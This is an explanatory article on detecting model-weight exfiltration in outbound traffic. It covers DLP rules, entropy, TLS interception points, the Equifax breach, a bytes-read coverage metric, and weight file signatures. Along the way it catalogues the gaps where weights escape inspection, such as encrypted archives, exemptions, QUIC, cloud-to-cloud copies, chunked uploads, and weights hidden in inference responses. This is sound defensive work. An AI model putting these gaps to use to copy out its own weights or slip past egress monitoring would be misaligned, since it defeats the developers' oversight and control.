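# Detecting model weights in outbound network traffic: content inspection and data loss prevention

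## What model weights are and what data loss prevention looks for

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model acquires in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model if they also have its code. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, notes that weights can leave a data centre only physically, for example on a hard drive, or through the internet connection. Traffic that leaves a network is called egress, and defenders usually inspect it with data loss prevention (DLP) software, which identifies sensitive data by its content or context and then logs, reports or blocks its movement.

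Organisations use data loss prevention (DLP) software mostly to keep customer records and confidential documents from leaking. A file of model weights is a very long sequence of binary numbers that can look like noise, and it may be compressed or encrypted when it reaches the defender. It is unclear whether software built for documents can recognise it.

### Weights, number formats and shards

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how AI developers could protect their weights and explained why a thief would want these above anything else. Stealing the weights gives a thief the result of training without the expense, which RAND cites as a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison, and RAND estimates it costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief would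 also need the architecture, the arrangement of layers into which the weights fit, but might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked permanently, and the press reports it cites concern Meta and the French company Mistral.

How much space a weight takes depends on its number format. In bf16, a common format for large models, each weight occupies 16 bits, or two bytes. The fp8 format takes one byte per weight, and 4-bit formats take half a byte. The size of a model follows by multiplication:

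10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 TB

A trillion parameters take up 2 TB in bf16, 1 TB in fp8 and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. SGLang's deployment guide *Ling 2.5 1T* covers an openly available trillion-parameter model in bf16 that needs at least two server nodes to run.

Engineers often quantise weights, converting them to a smaller, less precise format so that the model runs on less hardware. They rarely quantise all the weights equally. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a paper on hidden computation in language models, used a 4-bit version of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI. Only its routed experts (sub-networks of which the model activates a few for each token) had 4-bit weights, while the attention layers and several other parts stayed at 16 bits. Each group of 128 quantised weights also shares a scale factor, which takes up additional space.

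Real files are therefore larger than the simple multiplication suggests. *ThinkBit* (2026), a paper on quantisation, lists in its references two files of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with a nominal 0.6 billion parameters. The 8-bit file has 639,447,744 bytes and the 4-bit file 396,705,472, or about 8.5 and 5.3 bits per parameter. The model card for *Kimi K3* on Hugging Face, a site where many developers publish their models, gives 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format, which requires at least 1.4 TB. Model weights can thus differ in size by a factor of several thousand, which matters a good deal for any defence that relies on weights being big.

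Large models also tend to travel in pieces. Software splits the weights into shards, files of limited size, so that a computer can load them one at a time and needs only enough memory for the model plus the largest shard. An example in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* saves a model with a limit of 5 GB per shard, which produces six numbered files in safetensors, a common format for weights, along with an index and two configuration files. At the same limit, the 2 TB model would become 400 shards, which a defender may see hours apart and on different connections. Even a single shard is good evidence that somebody is moving a model, although it cannot run as one.

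### What a DLP rule can match

Vendors built DLP around text. A rule for payment cards, for example, matches runs of 16 digits and then checks the last digit, which card issuers calculate from the others to catch typing errors. Keyword rules match a list of terms, such as "confidential" or a project's code name. To protect a particular document, the operator registers the original, and the software stores fingerprints, which are short values computed from the content. The software raises an alert when a later copy yields the same values.

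The card rule and the keyword rule are no use for detecting an array of weights, because the weights are stored as binary numbers rather than text. The weight 0.0137, for example, is six characters in a text file, where a digit rule can match it. In bf16 it is two bytes, which read as text are a backtick and a less-than sign. If we assume for simplicity that every byte value is equally likely in a file of weights, a scanner would have to go through some 17 billion copies of the 2 TB model, on average, to find one run of 16 digits by chance. A short keyword would instead produce many false matches, since any given four-letter code name would appear by chance more than 400 times in a single copy.

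Weight files contain little searchable text, which roughly fits the complaint in Cyberhaven's *How AI companies can use data lineage to stop IP theft* that many scanners either skip these files or return noise, and that very large files make inspection slow or infeasible. Cyberhaven sells a rival kind of product, so its account of what older tools cannot do is partly a sales pitch, but the point about searchable text doesn't depend on that account. Registration is less tied to text because software can compute a fingerprint from any bytes, but converting the same model to another number format changes those bytes. A purpose-built detector could use more evidence than a text rule, since weight files have recognisable headers and the bits inside the numbers are less random than they look.

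Few organisations seem to have such a detector. NVIDIA notes in *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* that organisations often protect weights as part of their DLP programmes, but use the same methods to detect model files as they do for other sensitive data. Newer products go beyond fixed patterns. Cisco describes a DLP engine that uses AI techniques to detect intellectual property, but its examples are both text: patent applications in cloud storage and source code that engineers give to chatbots.

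### Byte entropy and false positives

Software can also measure data that it cannot read. The most common measure is byte entropy, which expresses how evenly the 256 possible byte values occur. If the value *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the data, the entropy in bits per byte is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In the eight bytes AAAABBCC, A makes up half the data and contributes ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits to the entropy. B and C each make up a quarter and each contribute ¼ × 2 = 0.5 bits, so the total is 1.5 bits per byte. Eight As would give 0, and data in which all 256 byte values occur equally often would give the maximum, 8.

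The formula comes from compression theory. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) notes that the entropy of a source of independent symbols is the smallest average number of bits per symbol that a lossless code can achieve. A long file with the proportions of AAAABBCC, in random order, could shrink to about 19% of its size. A random file at 8 bits per byte could not shrink at all, which is why good compression and good encryption both produce data with a score near 8. The measure ignores order, so a file that repeatedly counts from 0 to 255 scores a perfect 8, even though a one-line program could reproduce it. A high score is a reason to look further, but it gives little information about what the data are.

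Whatever threshold a defender sets on such a score, some harmless files will exceed it. The share of harmless files that a detector flags is its false-positive rate. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a network that sends a million harmless files a day produces a thousand false alarms a day. If real thefts happen once in several years, practically every alarm that an analyst opens will be false.

### Accident, insider, intruder

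How well any detection method works depends on who is sending the weights. The easiest case to detect is an accidental upload, such as when an engineer copies a saved model to a public storage folder or adds the wrong directory to a code repository. The engineer isn't hiding anything, so the file keeps its name, format and headers, and any inspection software on the engineer's computer is working normally.

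An insider with permitted tools is harder to catch, because this person has a valid account, ordinary reasons to handle large files, and an approved program for uploading them. The files may be in an encrypted archive, which inspection software can neither parse nor decode, and people also use such archives for innocent purposes. In its May 2025 account of its ASL-3 protections (safeguards for its more capable models), Anthropic says the standard covers basic insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights, but not sophisticated insiders, who have such access or can request it. This division is awkward for egress inspection because the people with access to the weights are the ones who could upload them most easily.

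An intruder who controls the sending machine is the worst case, because they can alter the data before it reaches any inspection further along and can interfere with inspection software on the machine itself. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an extreme version, in which the attacker controls an inference server, the machine that runs the model and answers users. The attacker hides pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking responses, so the traffic contains no weight file.

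### The traffic that is supposed to leave

A detector has to find weights among the data that a developer means to send, most obviously model responses. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues note that inference providers must let large volumes of data flow in and out of their data centres, often hundreds of gigabytes per day. At 500 GB of outbound data a day, the 2 TB model equals four days of normal traffic, so a patient thief could steal the whole model without the extra volume standing out.

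Staff also generate outbound traffic. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt (2024) mentions remote-login sessions, whose total traffic he expects to be tiny. A commenter on the post added that employees download server logs or the output of large automated tests to analyse on their own workstations. Code and datasets leave the network too. Code is text and fairly easy to tell from weights, but a scientific dataset may be a large array of floating-point numbers, and a rule that flags every such array will flag the dataset.

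Anthropic requires partners that host its models to apply security controls equivalent to its own, which implies that some transfers of weights to outside environments are approved. An approved copy and a stolen copy can be byte-for-byte identical, so content inspection can at best establish that weights are leaving. Determining whether the transfer is authorized requires other records of the destination, the account, and whether someone signed off on it.

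### Inspection or hard limits

Some researchers doubt that inspecting the content of this traffic is the right approach and would rather measure its volume. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues point out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 GB by any method, which is half of one percent of the 2 TB model. The defender does not need to know what the data are or trust the machine that sent them.

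Greenblatt expects the total data a developer's best model outputs over its lifetime to be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, and he thinks heavily compressing the responses might bring that total below the size of the model. He put the chance that such a limit would cheaply prevent weights from being stolen, except through a physical break-in, at about 25%, and the chance that limits would at least be a useful line of defence at about 60%. A commenter was less hopeful and imagined a leak of 128 bytes per user session. At a billion sessions a month, a 0.64 TB model would leak in full in about five months.

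The case for inspection is that it makes the outgoing channel less useful to a thief. Karvonen proposes running outgoing text through a language model and holding back any text to which the model assigns a low probability, since terabytes of weights are hard to disguise as likely sentences. In the discussion under Greenblatt's post, one commenter argued that such filtering is strictly worse than compression and that the two do not combine, because well-compressed data look random to any filter. Someone replied that they do combine if the filter comes first. That order works only if the filter and the outgoing connection are easier to secure than the rest of the data centre, which seems to me the crux of the exchange.

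Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues defend detection more generally, arguing that any working detector forces the attacker to choose between a real risk of discovery and a leak slow enough to escape notice. They estimate that leaking slowly can stretch a theft from days to months or years. They also note that an alarm can come too late, for example if 10,000 compromised servers each send one ten-thousandth of the weights at once. For the 2 TB model, that is 200 MB per server, and the transfer could finish before anyone reads the alert. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) concede that checking responses can limit the hidden channel but cannot remove it, because a server has to answer its users.

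Anthropic has begun by limiting egress bandwidth, and treats the limits partly as an aid to detection. It describes these controls as preliminary and experimental, and expects the limits to become low enough over time that stealing weights unnoticed would be very difficult. It reports that the work has already required it to learn how data leaves its systems.

Much of the disagreement comes from considering different threats and different models. A byte limit enforced on another machine is the stronger defence against an intruder who controls the sending machine, because it works even if the intruder disguises all the outgoing data. But it may do nothing to stop an accidental upload. A budget of 10 GB would let through 25 copies of the 4-bit Qwen file, so a developer who wants to keep a model of that size private has to recognise the file itself.

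## Choosing where to inspect and decrypting TLS traffic

Inspection software has to read a file to recognise it, but most traffic leaving a company's network is encrypted, usually with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "https" in a web address. A device that doesn't decrypt a TLS connection can record only its endpoints, timing and number of bytes, which can look the same for a folder of photographs and a shard of a model. To inspect the content, a defender can decrypt the traffic on its way out or examine the file before it is encrypted, such as on the computer that sends it.

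### How TLS interception works

In an ordinary TLS connection, the server presents a certificate, a statement signed by a certificate authority that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain. Every browser or operating system has a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts, called the root store. The client and server then agree on encryption keys that no device between them can work out. Such a device also cannot impersonate the server, because no accepted authority should sign a certificate linking the server's domain to the device's key.

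When an engineer uploads a file from a company laptop to an outside storage site, TLS interception relies on a certificate authority that the company has added to the laptop's list of trusted authorities.

1. Beforehand, the company creates its own certificate authority and installs the authority's root certificate on the laptop. It gives the signing key to a proxy, a server that relays connections.
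2. The laptop opens a connection to the storage site. The proxy answers in the site's place and generates a certificate for the site's domain on the spot, signed with the company's key.
3. The laptop checks the certificate, finds the company's authority in its root store, and sets up a TLS session with the proxy.
4. The proxy sets up a second TLS session with the real site. It has to check the site's own certificate, because the laptop never receives it.
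5. The laptop encrypts the file with the keys of the first session. The proxy decrypts it, and DLP software examines the plaintext.
6. If the rules permit the upload, the proxy encrypts the file again with the keys of the second session and sends it on.

Users are unlikely to notice any of this unless they examine the certificate by hand, as Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017) note in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*. The root certificate may need to be installed in more than one place. Firefox has a separate root store from the operating system's, so administrators had to add the company's authority there as well, and Durumeric and colleagues suspect that this extra step put some organisations off. Many Python programs also carry their own list of authorities, which matters if a company's engineers move models with Python scripts.

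A company may already own such a proxy but not use it to inspect uploads. *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019), a notice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines TLS inspection as a process for decrypting, inspecting and re-encrypting incoming traffic. This definition fits a proxy bought to catch malware in downloads. To find weights, the proxy has to pass the full body of each outgoing request to the DLP software, however large it is.

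### Four places to inspect

An endpoint agent is inspection software on the computer that sends the data. It can read a file from the disk before any program compresses or encrypts it, so it does not need to intercept TLS. Durumeric and colleagues similarly note that antivirus software already has access to local files and the browser's memory, and they urge its makers to reconsider intercepting TLS. However, the person being monitored may be able to tamper with the agent, because it runs on the computer they use. The agent also covers only the computers where it is installed, and a company that manages its staff's laptops carefully may have no agent on the servers that train and run its models.

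A forward proxy is a separate server through which an organisation's computers send their outbound connections. An intruder on a laptop does not control the proxy, and one proxy can serve thousands of machines. But it receives traffic only from programs configured to use it, and it normally decrypts only web traffic. Some vendors host the proxy in the cloud, so it can cover a laptop in a hotel as long as the laptop still sends its traffic through the proxy.

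A network gateway connects a site's network to the internet, so all the site's internet traffic passes through it, however the sending program is configured. Many gateways can also intercept TLS. But TLS interception cannot decrypt protocols that use their own encryption, such as SSH, which engineers use for remote login and file copying. For those connections, the gateway can inspect only addresses and byte counts.

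None of these three handles the data when someone copies files between two cloud accounts. The engineer's laptop sends the storage provider a command of perhaps a few hundred bytes, and the provider's machines copy the 2 TB model from the company's account to another, so the model never passes through the laptop or the company's network. A proxy that decrypts the command could flag an unfamiliar destination account, but only the storage service has both the data and a record of the copy. Inspection there means scanning the stored files and reading the service's access logs.

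| Inspection point | What it can read | What never reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint agent | Files on the computer, before encryption | Data from machines without the agent; the content of copies between cloud accounts |
| Forward proxy | Decrypted web traffic from programs that use it | Programs that connect directly; laptops that bypass it; the content of copies between cloud accounts |
| Network gateway | Addresses and byte counts for everything leaving the site; content where it can decrypt | Laptops on other networks; the content of copies between cloud accounts |
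| Cloud storage service | Stored files and the log of who copied them | Files that go from a laptop or server straight to another destination |

Only the endpoint agent can inspect files copied to a removable drive. The table also leaves out the model's responses to its users. These don't pass through a forward proxy, which handles connections started by the organisation's own machines, because users start the connections from outside. The developer can read this traffic where its servers terminate the TLS connection, since it holds their private keys.

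A model developer should probably start inspection at the storage service, because it holds the full set of weights in readable form, and then add the gateway in front of the servers that can read them. Endpoint agents are better suited to catching accidental uploads.

### Connections that a proxy cannot open

Some programs reject the proxy's certificate even when the company's authority is in the root store. A program that uses certificate pinning accepts only the server key its maker built into it. Durumeric and colleagues report that Chrome, Firefox and Safari skipped this check when the certificate led to an authority that an administrator had installed, and that Internet Explorer and Edge did not support pinning. But other software, such as file-synchronisation clients and phone apps, may enforce its own pins. The connection then fails, and the administrator has to choose between blocking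 the program and letting its traffic through unread.

Mutual authentication prevents the proxy from connecting to the server as the client. The server requires a certificate from the client, and the client proves that it owns the certificate by signing a record of the session's opening messages. The proxy cannot produce this signature because it lacks the client's private key. It cannot forward the client's signature either, because the client signed the messages of its session with the proxy, and the server expects a signature over the messages of the proxy's session with the server. Companies often use mutual authentication between automated systems, which are also the most likely to transfer large files.

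HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's protocol, runs over QUIC, a transport protocol with TLS encryption built in. QUIC uses UDP rather than TCP, the older protocol for which most inspection products were originally built. A proxy without QUIC support cannot decrypt this traffic. Many administrators block QUIC at the gateway, so browsers fall back to TCP and the proxy can work as before. Blocking is reasonable for staff browsing, which it usually slows slightly.

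An intercepting proxy works with TLS 1.3, the current version, because it takes part in both sessions and has the keys to both. TLS 1.3 is often listed as an obstacle to inspection, but it mainly affects a different method. Under older versions, a company could copy its web server's private key to a monitoring device, which then decrypted the traffic without taking part in the connection. Pomcor's *Protocol-Level Details of the TLS 1.3 Visibility Solution* (2020) explains that TLS 1.3 dropped the key exchanges that made this possible. Both sides now create fresh keys for each connection, so someone who later steals the server's private key cannot decrypt old recordings, a property called forward secrecy. The older method never worked for uploads to somebody else's server, because the company did not have that server's key.

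The change does matter for traffic to and from a company's own servers, including those that run its models. In *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, Souppaya, Wells and colleagues (2025) say that the change forces companies to stay on the previous version or find another way to read their internal traffic. An earlier draft by Souppaya, Polk and colleagues (2023) describes two ways of managing the keys. The server can reuse a Diffie-Hellman key, its half of the key agreement, for a limited period and share it with the monitoring device, or the company can store each session's keys for the device to use. Both weaken forward secrecy, because anyone who obtains the stored keys can decrypt the traffic they protected.

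NIST published the final guide, SP 1800-37, in September 2025. According to NIST's announcement, *Now Available*, the guide covers application servers inside an enterprise's own data centres. It can therefore help a developer examine what its model servers send, but it is of little use for inspecting uploads to outside sites, where interception at a proxy is still the usual method.

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the name of the site a client wants to reach. Clients normally send this name unencrypted in their first message, the Client Hello, and many gateways use it to decide whether to block, decrypt or ignore a connection. With ECH, the client encrypts the real name, and the gateway can read only the name of the hosting company in front of the site, which may serve millions of other sites. ECH is no longer experimental; the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains TLS, has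 approved it as a Proposed Standard, RFC 9849. To accommodate company proxies, the design lets a client try again without ECH if a proxy on a managed computer cannot process it. ECH most hinders gateways that sort traffic by name and never decrypt it.

Administrators create the remaining gap when they exempt some traffic from inspection. They exempt traffic to banks and hospitals to protect employees' privacy, programs with pinned certificates because interception breaks them, and sometimes backup services because the transfers are too large to inspect comfortably. An exemption for a whole cloud provider covers all of that provider's customers, so it allows uploads to a stranger's account as well as to the company's own. Unavoidable exemptions should name the program, machine and account as narrowly as the product allows. Backup exemptions deserve the most suspicion because they allow large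 transfers, such as a model's weights.

### Encryption underneath the TLS layer

Even if a proxy can inspect every connection, it removes only the encryption that TLS adds. If someone encrypts a file before uploading it, the proxy has no key for that encryption. Software at the proxy can then measure the file but cannot parse it or compare its contents with a model.

Another inspection point may do better, depending on where the file was encrypted. An endpoint agent can read the original if someone encrypts it on a computer the agent covers, and a storage service can log that an account downloaded 400 shards before anyone archived them. If the file was encrypted on an uncovered machine, the defender has only the unreadable file and the circumstances around it. Telling an encrypted file from a compressed one and deciding whether to block it are separate problems.

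This limit weakens the case for using interception against a determined insider, but the case for using it against accidents remains fairly strong. It also means a company can report that it decrypts 100% of its TLS traffic and still be unable to read its largest outgoing files.

### What interception costs

A proxy that decrypts everything collects passwords, medical details and private messages in one place, and holds a key for signing certificates that every company computer accepts. The National Security Agency's 2019 guidance, *Managing Risk from Transport Layer Security Inspection*, warns that an attacker who gains control of the proxy's certificate authority could issue certificates for any site, and that an administrator could misuse access to the decrypted traffic. It recommends limiting what each administrator can do and having someone else audit their work. It also advises companies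 to decrypt and inspect each connection only once, because chains of proxies obscure the original certificate and make faults hard to diagnose.

The proxy can also make the outgoing connection less secure than the one it replaced. The laptop's browser may be up to date, but its settings apply only to the session with the proxy, and the data's security on the open internet depends on the proxy's TLS software. Durumeric and colleagues measured this effect in 2015 and 2016.

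Their method used the list of supported cryptographic options that a browser sends at the start of each connection, which is characteristic of that browser. An intercepting proxy sends its own list instead, but the web request inside the connection usually still names the original browser, so a server can check whether the list matches the named browser. For example, none of the four main browsers had ever supported a TLS extension called Heartbeat, so if a connection offered Heartbeat and the request named Chrome, something had intercepted it.

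The researchers applied such tests to 7.75 billion connection openings at three services. They found interception on 4.0% of connections to Firefox's update servers, 6.2% at a group of shopping sites, and 10.9% of US connections to Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for other sites. Two earlier studies had found 0.2% and 0.4%. The Cloudflare figure is the least certain of the three. The researchers first measured 31% worldwide, but they thought automated traffic with false browser names had inflated that rate. They got 10.9% after filtering out suspicious traffic and keeping only large US networks that mainly serve end users.

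These numbers don't measure how many companies look for leaks, because much of the interception wasn't done by companies' proxies. Of the intercepted shopping connections that the researchers could trace to a product, antivirus software intercepted 58% and corporate proxies 35%.

The researchers graded twelve corporate proxies in their default settings and found that eleven exposed connections to known attacks. Five had severe flaws, and three of those did not properly check the outside server's certificate, which the proxy must do in place of the browser (step 4 above). Of the shopping connections that had passed through a corporate device, 62.3% were less secure than the browser's own connection would have been, and 0.9% were more secure. An attacker on the path could have intercepted and decrypted 58.1% of all the shopping connections that had passed through a corporate device.

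The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for how many connections became less secure across all kinds of interception software. Its introduction gives 97% for Firefox, 32% for the shopping sites and 54% for Cloudflare, while its results table gives 65.7%, 26.5% and 45.3%. The table's figures are safer to use because they match the detailed discussion. The results may also overrepresent bad products, because the method can miss a proxy that copies the browser's options, and the only corporate product with a top grade copied the browser's ciphers.

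These findings describe products from early 2016, before TLS 1.3, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for a proxy bought today. The concern remains, however, because the proxy still makes the outside connection and the user still cannot see how secure that connection is. The study found that many of the products could be made more secure with some extra configuration, which administrators had apparently not done. It advises administrators to send test connections through the proxy to public sites that check a client's TLS settings. A company protecting model weights could reasonably add a site with an invalid certificate to the test and confirm that the proxy refuses to connect.

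Processing capacity is the easiest requirement to estimate. The 500 GB of daily outbound traffic in the earlier example averages about 46 megabits per second, which is very little for a modern proxy. Peaks are harder to handle. At 10 gigabits per second, sending the 2 TB model takes about 27 minutes, during which the proxy has to decrypt, examine and re-encrypt 1.25 GB every second. A proxy that cannot keep up has to delay the transfer, fail closed by blocking it, or fail open by letting it through uninspected. Some products also stop scanning above a certain file size, whatever the connection speed.

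### Equifax and the expired certificate

The best-documented failure of traffic inspection happened at Equifax, a US company that keeps credit records. Its inspection device relied on a certificate that the company let expire, and encrypted traffic then passed through uninspected for many months before anyone corrected the problem.

In the meantime, according to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, attackers began to extract data on 13 May 2017 through a flaw in the Equifax website where consumers dispute errors in their credit records. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords, which let them into further databases, and ran about 9,000 queries. The House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018) states that the attackers located unencrypted personal data 265 times. They took the data out in small portions over ordinary encrypted web connections,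 so it looked like normal traffic. The attack lasted about 76 days and exposed the records of at least 145.5 million people.

The two investigations disagree about how long the device had not been inspecting encrypted traffic. GAO says the certificate expired about 10 months before the breach, which would put the lapse around July 2016 and the total gap at about a year. The House committee says the device had been inactive for 19 months, which would put the lapse around the start of 2016 if the count ends with the certificate's renewal. GAO worked from Equifax's documents and interviews with its officials, while the committee's staff reviewed over 122,000 pages and interviewed three former employees. That gives the longer figure some support, although neither account explains the difference. In both accounts, the device inspected no encrypted traffic during the 76 days.

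Equifax renewed the certificate on 29 July 2017, which let the device read the traffic again, and noticed the attack the same day. According to GAO, an administrator recognised signs of an intrusion, such as system commands running outside normal operations. SecurityWeek's summary of the House report says that Equifax identified suspicious web traffic from an internet address in China. Neither account attributes the discovery to a rule that recognised outgoing consumer records.

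For detecting stolen weights, the case is therefore good evidence for decryption but only weak evidence for content matching. An intruder who issues commands to a compromised model server might leave similar signs. But an employee who uploads weight shards from an office laptop with an approved program would produce no strange commands and no foreign visitor, so detection would depend on recognising the file itself.

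The certificate was one of over 300 that Equifax had allowed to expire, 79 of them for monitoring business-critical domains, according to the House Oversight Committee's announcement, *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). A calendar of expiry dates would help with this fault, but inspection can also stop because of a new exemption, a software update or a routing change, which a calendar would not catch.

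### Measuring the share of bytes read

A defender can catch all of these faults by measuring, every day, how much of the outbound traffic the inspection software actually read:

share read = bytes decrypted and parsed ÷ all bytes sent out

The total bytes sent and the bytes read need to come from different equipment. If the proxy supplies both, traffic that bypasses the proxy is missing from both, and the share read stays near 100% no matter how much escapes. The total should come from counters on the network's edge routers and from the cloud provider's transfer logs, and the bytes read should come from the inspection points. A file counts as read only if the software could parse its contents, so an encrypted archive inside a decrypted connection counts as unread.

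Measuring in bytes rather than connections also matters. If a proxy inspects 999 uploads of 1 MB each and skips one 200 GB backup, it has inspected 99.9% of the connections but only about 0.5% of the data.

Here is how the measure might look for a developer that sends out 500 GB in a day. The figures are invented.

| Path | Sent | Read | Share read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model responses | 400 GB | 400 GB | 100% |
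| Staff uploads through the proxy | 60 GB | 54 GB | 90% |
| Exempt destinations | 30 GB | 0 GB | 0% |
| QUIC and other protocols | 10 GB | 0 GB | 0% |
| Total | 500 GB | 454 GB | 91% |

The unread 46 GB is a small part of the total, but it could carry nine 5 GB shards a day, or the whole 2 TB model in about six weeks. Even a share of 99% would leave 5 GB unread, enough for one shard a day. The measure therefore cannot show that no weights have left, but it does show how large the gap is and where it is, so that someone can decide whether the exempt 30 GB is worth the risk.

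The overall share can also hide a failure. If the proxy stopped inspecting staff uploads, the share for that path would fall from 90% to zero, but the overall share would fall only from 91% to 80%, which a busy analyst might dismiss as an unusual day. Copies between cloud accounts need their own row for the same reason. If someone copied the 2 TB model to another account, the routers would still count 500 GB. The copy would appear only in the provider's log, and including it would raise the total to 2,500 GB and lower the inspected share to 18%.

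Routers count packet headers and retransmitted packets that the proxy does not, so small mismatches are normal, and a sudden change on one path is more informative than the exact level. A daily figure is too slow to stop a 27-minute transfer, but it is quick enough to reveal a fault like Equifax's. The share for the dispute website's encrypted traffic would have dropped to zero within a day of the certificate's expiry and stayed there until somebody renewed it.

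## Recognising unencrypted weight files

If an inspection point can read an outgoing file, the quickest way to recognise model weights is to check the start of the file. Most programs that save weights put a description of the contents at or near the front, in a layout strict enough for software to identify the format almost instantly. The file's name is weaker evidence because anyone can change it.

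When the beginning of a file is missing, the defender can still examine the weights. The floating-point format leaves a regular pattern in their bytes, even though the numbers look like noise. The pattern is strong in 16-bit weights and faint in most 4-bit ones.

### Headers and file structure

A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that hold one whole number, *n*. The next *n* bytes are a header in JSON (a text format for structured data), and the weights follow. According to *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025), the header lists the name, shape, data type and byte offsets of each of the tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up a model. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) identified such files by reading *n* and checking that the next *n* bytes were well-formed JSON.

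Some arithmetic makes the rule much stricter. If the header lists a bf16 tensor with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, its offsets have to span

4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes

and the last tensor has to end where the file ends. A harmless file of another type is very unlikely to pass both checks by chance. The header is also an exception to the rule that weight files contain little searchable text. Even an ordinary DLP keyword rule could match field names such as "data_offsets", provided the product reads the start of a binary file instead of skipping it.

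GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. A GGUF file starts with the four bytes "GGUF", followed by the version number, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries. The metadata usually include the model's architecture and often its name.

Files from PyTorch, a common framework for training models, are harder to recognise. They usually end in .pt, .pth or .bin and rely on pickle, Python's general method for saving objects. Newer PyTorch files are zip archives, so they open with the same four bytes as other zip files, including Word documents. The safetensors study looked inside each archive for signs of TorchScript (another PyTorch format) or NumPy (a Python library for numerical arrays), and classed everything else as an ordinary PyTorch file. That rule suited a study of model files alone, but on a company's outbound traffic it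 would label every Word document a model. A detector there needs to find items that PyTorch puts in its archives, such as the data.pkl file and the numbered arrays.

| Format | What to check | What a match establishes |
|---|---|---|
| safetensors | An 8-byte length, then JSON of that length with consistent offsets | Named numerical arrays, usually model weights |
| GGUF | The letters GGUF, then plausible counts | A model for llama.cpp or a compatible program |
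| PyTorch (newer) | A zip archive with data.pkl and numbered arrays | Saved PyTorch data, usually weights |
| PyTorch (older) | The pickle byte 0x80, then the strings "little_endian" and "protocol_version" | Saved PyTorch data, usually weights |
| HDF5 | The byte 0x89, then HDF | A scientific container that may hold weights |
| NumPy | The byte 0x93, then NUMPY | A numerical array of any kind |

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) applied several of these signatures to 4,023 model repositories from Hugging Face. It first selected files by extension, using a list of 16 that did not include .gguf. A DLP rule with the same list would miss a GGUF model even if its file had not been renamed.

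### What current detectors recognise

Many programs identify files with libmagic, the library behind the Unix "file" command. It gained GGUF support only in March 2025, after Peterson (2025), in *Add support for gguf files*, reported that version 5.46 labelled a GGUF model "data". His patch of about twenty lines made the command print the format version, architecture and number of tensors instead. A commenter welcomed the change because Ollama, a program for running models locally, stores its models under long hexadecimal names that don't indicate their contents. Inspection products that bundle an older libmagic will presumably still label GGUF models "data".

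Google's Magika identifies file types with a trained model instead of hand-written signatures. *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports that it recognises more than 200 file types and processes nearly 1,000 files a second on a laptop. The new types include PyTorch, NumPy, HDF5 and ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks. The announcement's examples do not include safetensors or GGUF, so a security team should test the tool on some of its own weight files before relying on it.

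Commercial software can parse these formats too. Palo Alto Networks' *supported model formats* lists safetensors, PyTorch, ONNX and NumPy among the formats that its model security scanner can read. It is less clear that products for outbound traffic can parse them. Cyberhaven advises companies to block direct downloads of files ending in .pt, .safetensors or .ckpt and to flag large binary uploads. These checks require no parsing and are mainly useful against accidental leaks.

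### Fragments without a header

All these signatures depend on position. The libmagic manual page, *magic(4)*, explains that each test compares the data at a particular offset with an expected value. A piece from the middle of a file has ordinary weights at that offset, so the test fails.

Every safetensors shard has its own header, so a detector can still recognise a model that has been split into shards. The 2 TB model in 400 shards has 400 headers to find. Detection becomes harder when an upload program cuts a shard into smaller parts. If it sends a 5 GB shard in 8 MB parts, the proxy handles 625 requests, and only the first contains the header. A proxy that examines each request separately will recognise that part and let through the other 624, which look like noise. To catch them, the proxy can reassemble the parts, which takes memory and time, or record that they belong to the same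 upload as the first.

Ransomware detectors, forensic tools and traffic analysers also often work with fragments that lack the metadata a parser needs, as De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues (2021) note in *Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data*. For weights, at least, the fragment itself contains useful evidence.

### How much information a bf16 weight carries

A bf16 number has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. Its value is

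(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.fraction

where "1.fraction" is a binary number between 1 and 2. The weight 0.0137, for example, is about 2⁻⁷ × 1.75. Its sign bit is 0, its exponent field is 120, and its fraction bits are 1100000, which stand for 0.75.

The exponent gives the rough size of the number, and the fraction gives its position within that size range. Eight exponent bits can describe 256 ranges, from far below a trillionth of a trillionth to far above a trillion trillion. Weights use very few of them. Suppose the weights follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. Their sizes, ignoring the sign, are then distributed like this:

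| Size of the weight | Share of weights |
|---|---|
| 1/16 or more | 0.2% |
| 1/32 to 1/16 | 11.6% |
| 1/64 to 1/32 | 31.6% |
| 1/128 to 1/64 | 26.1% |
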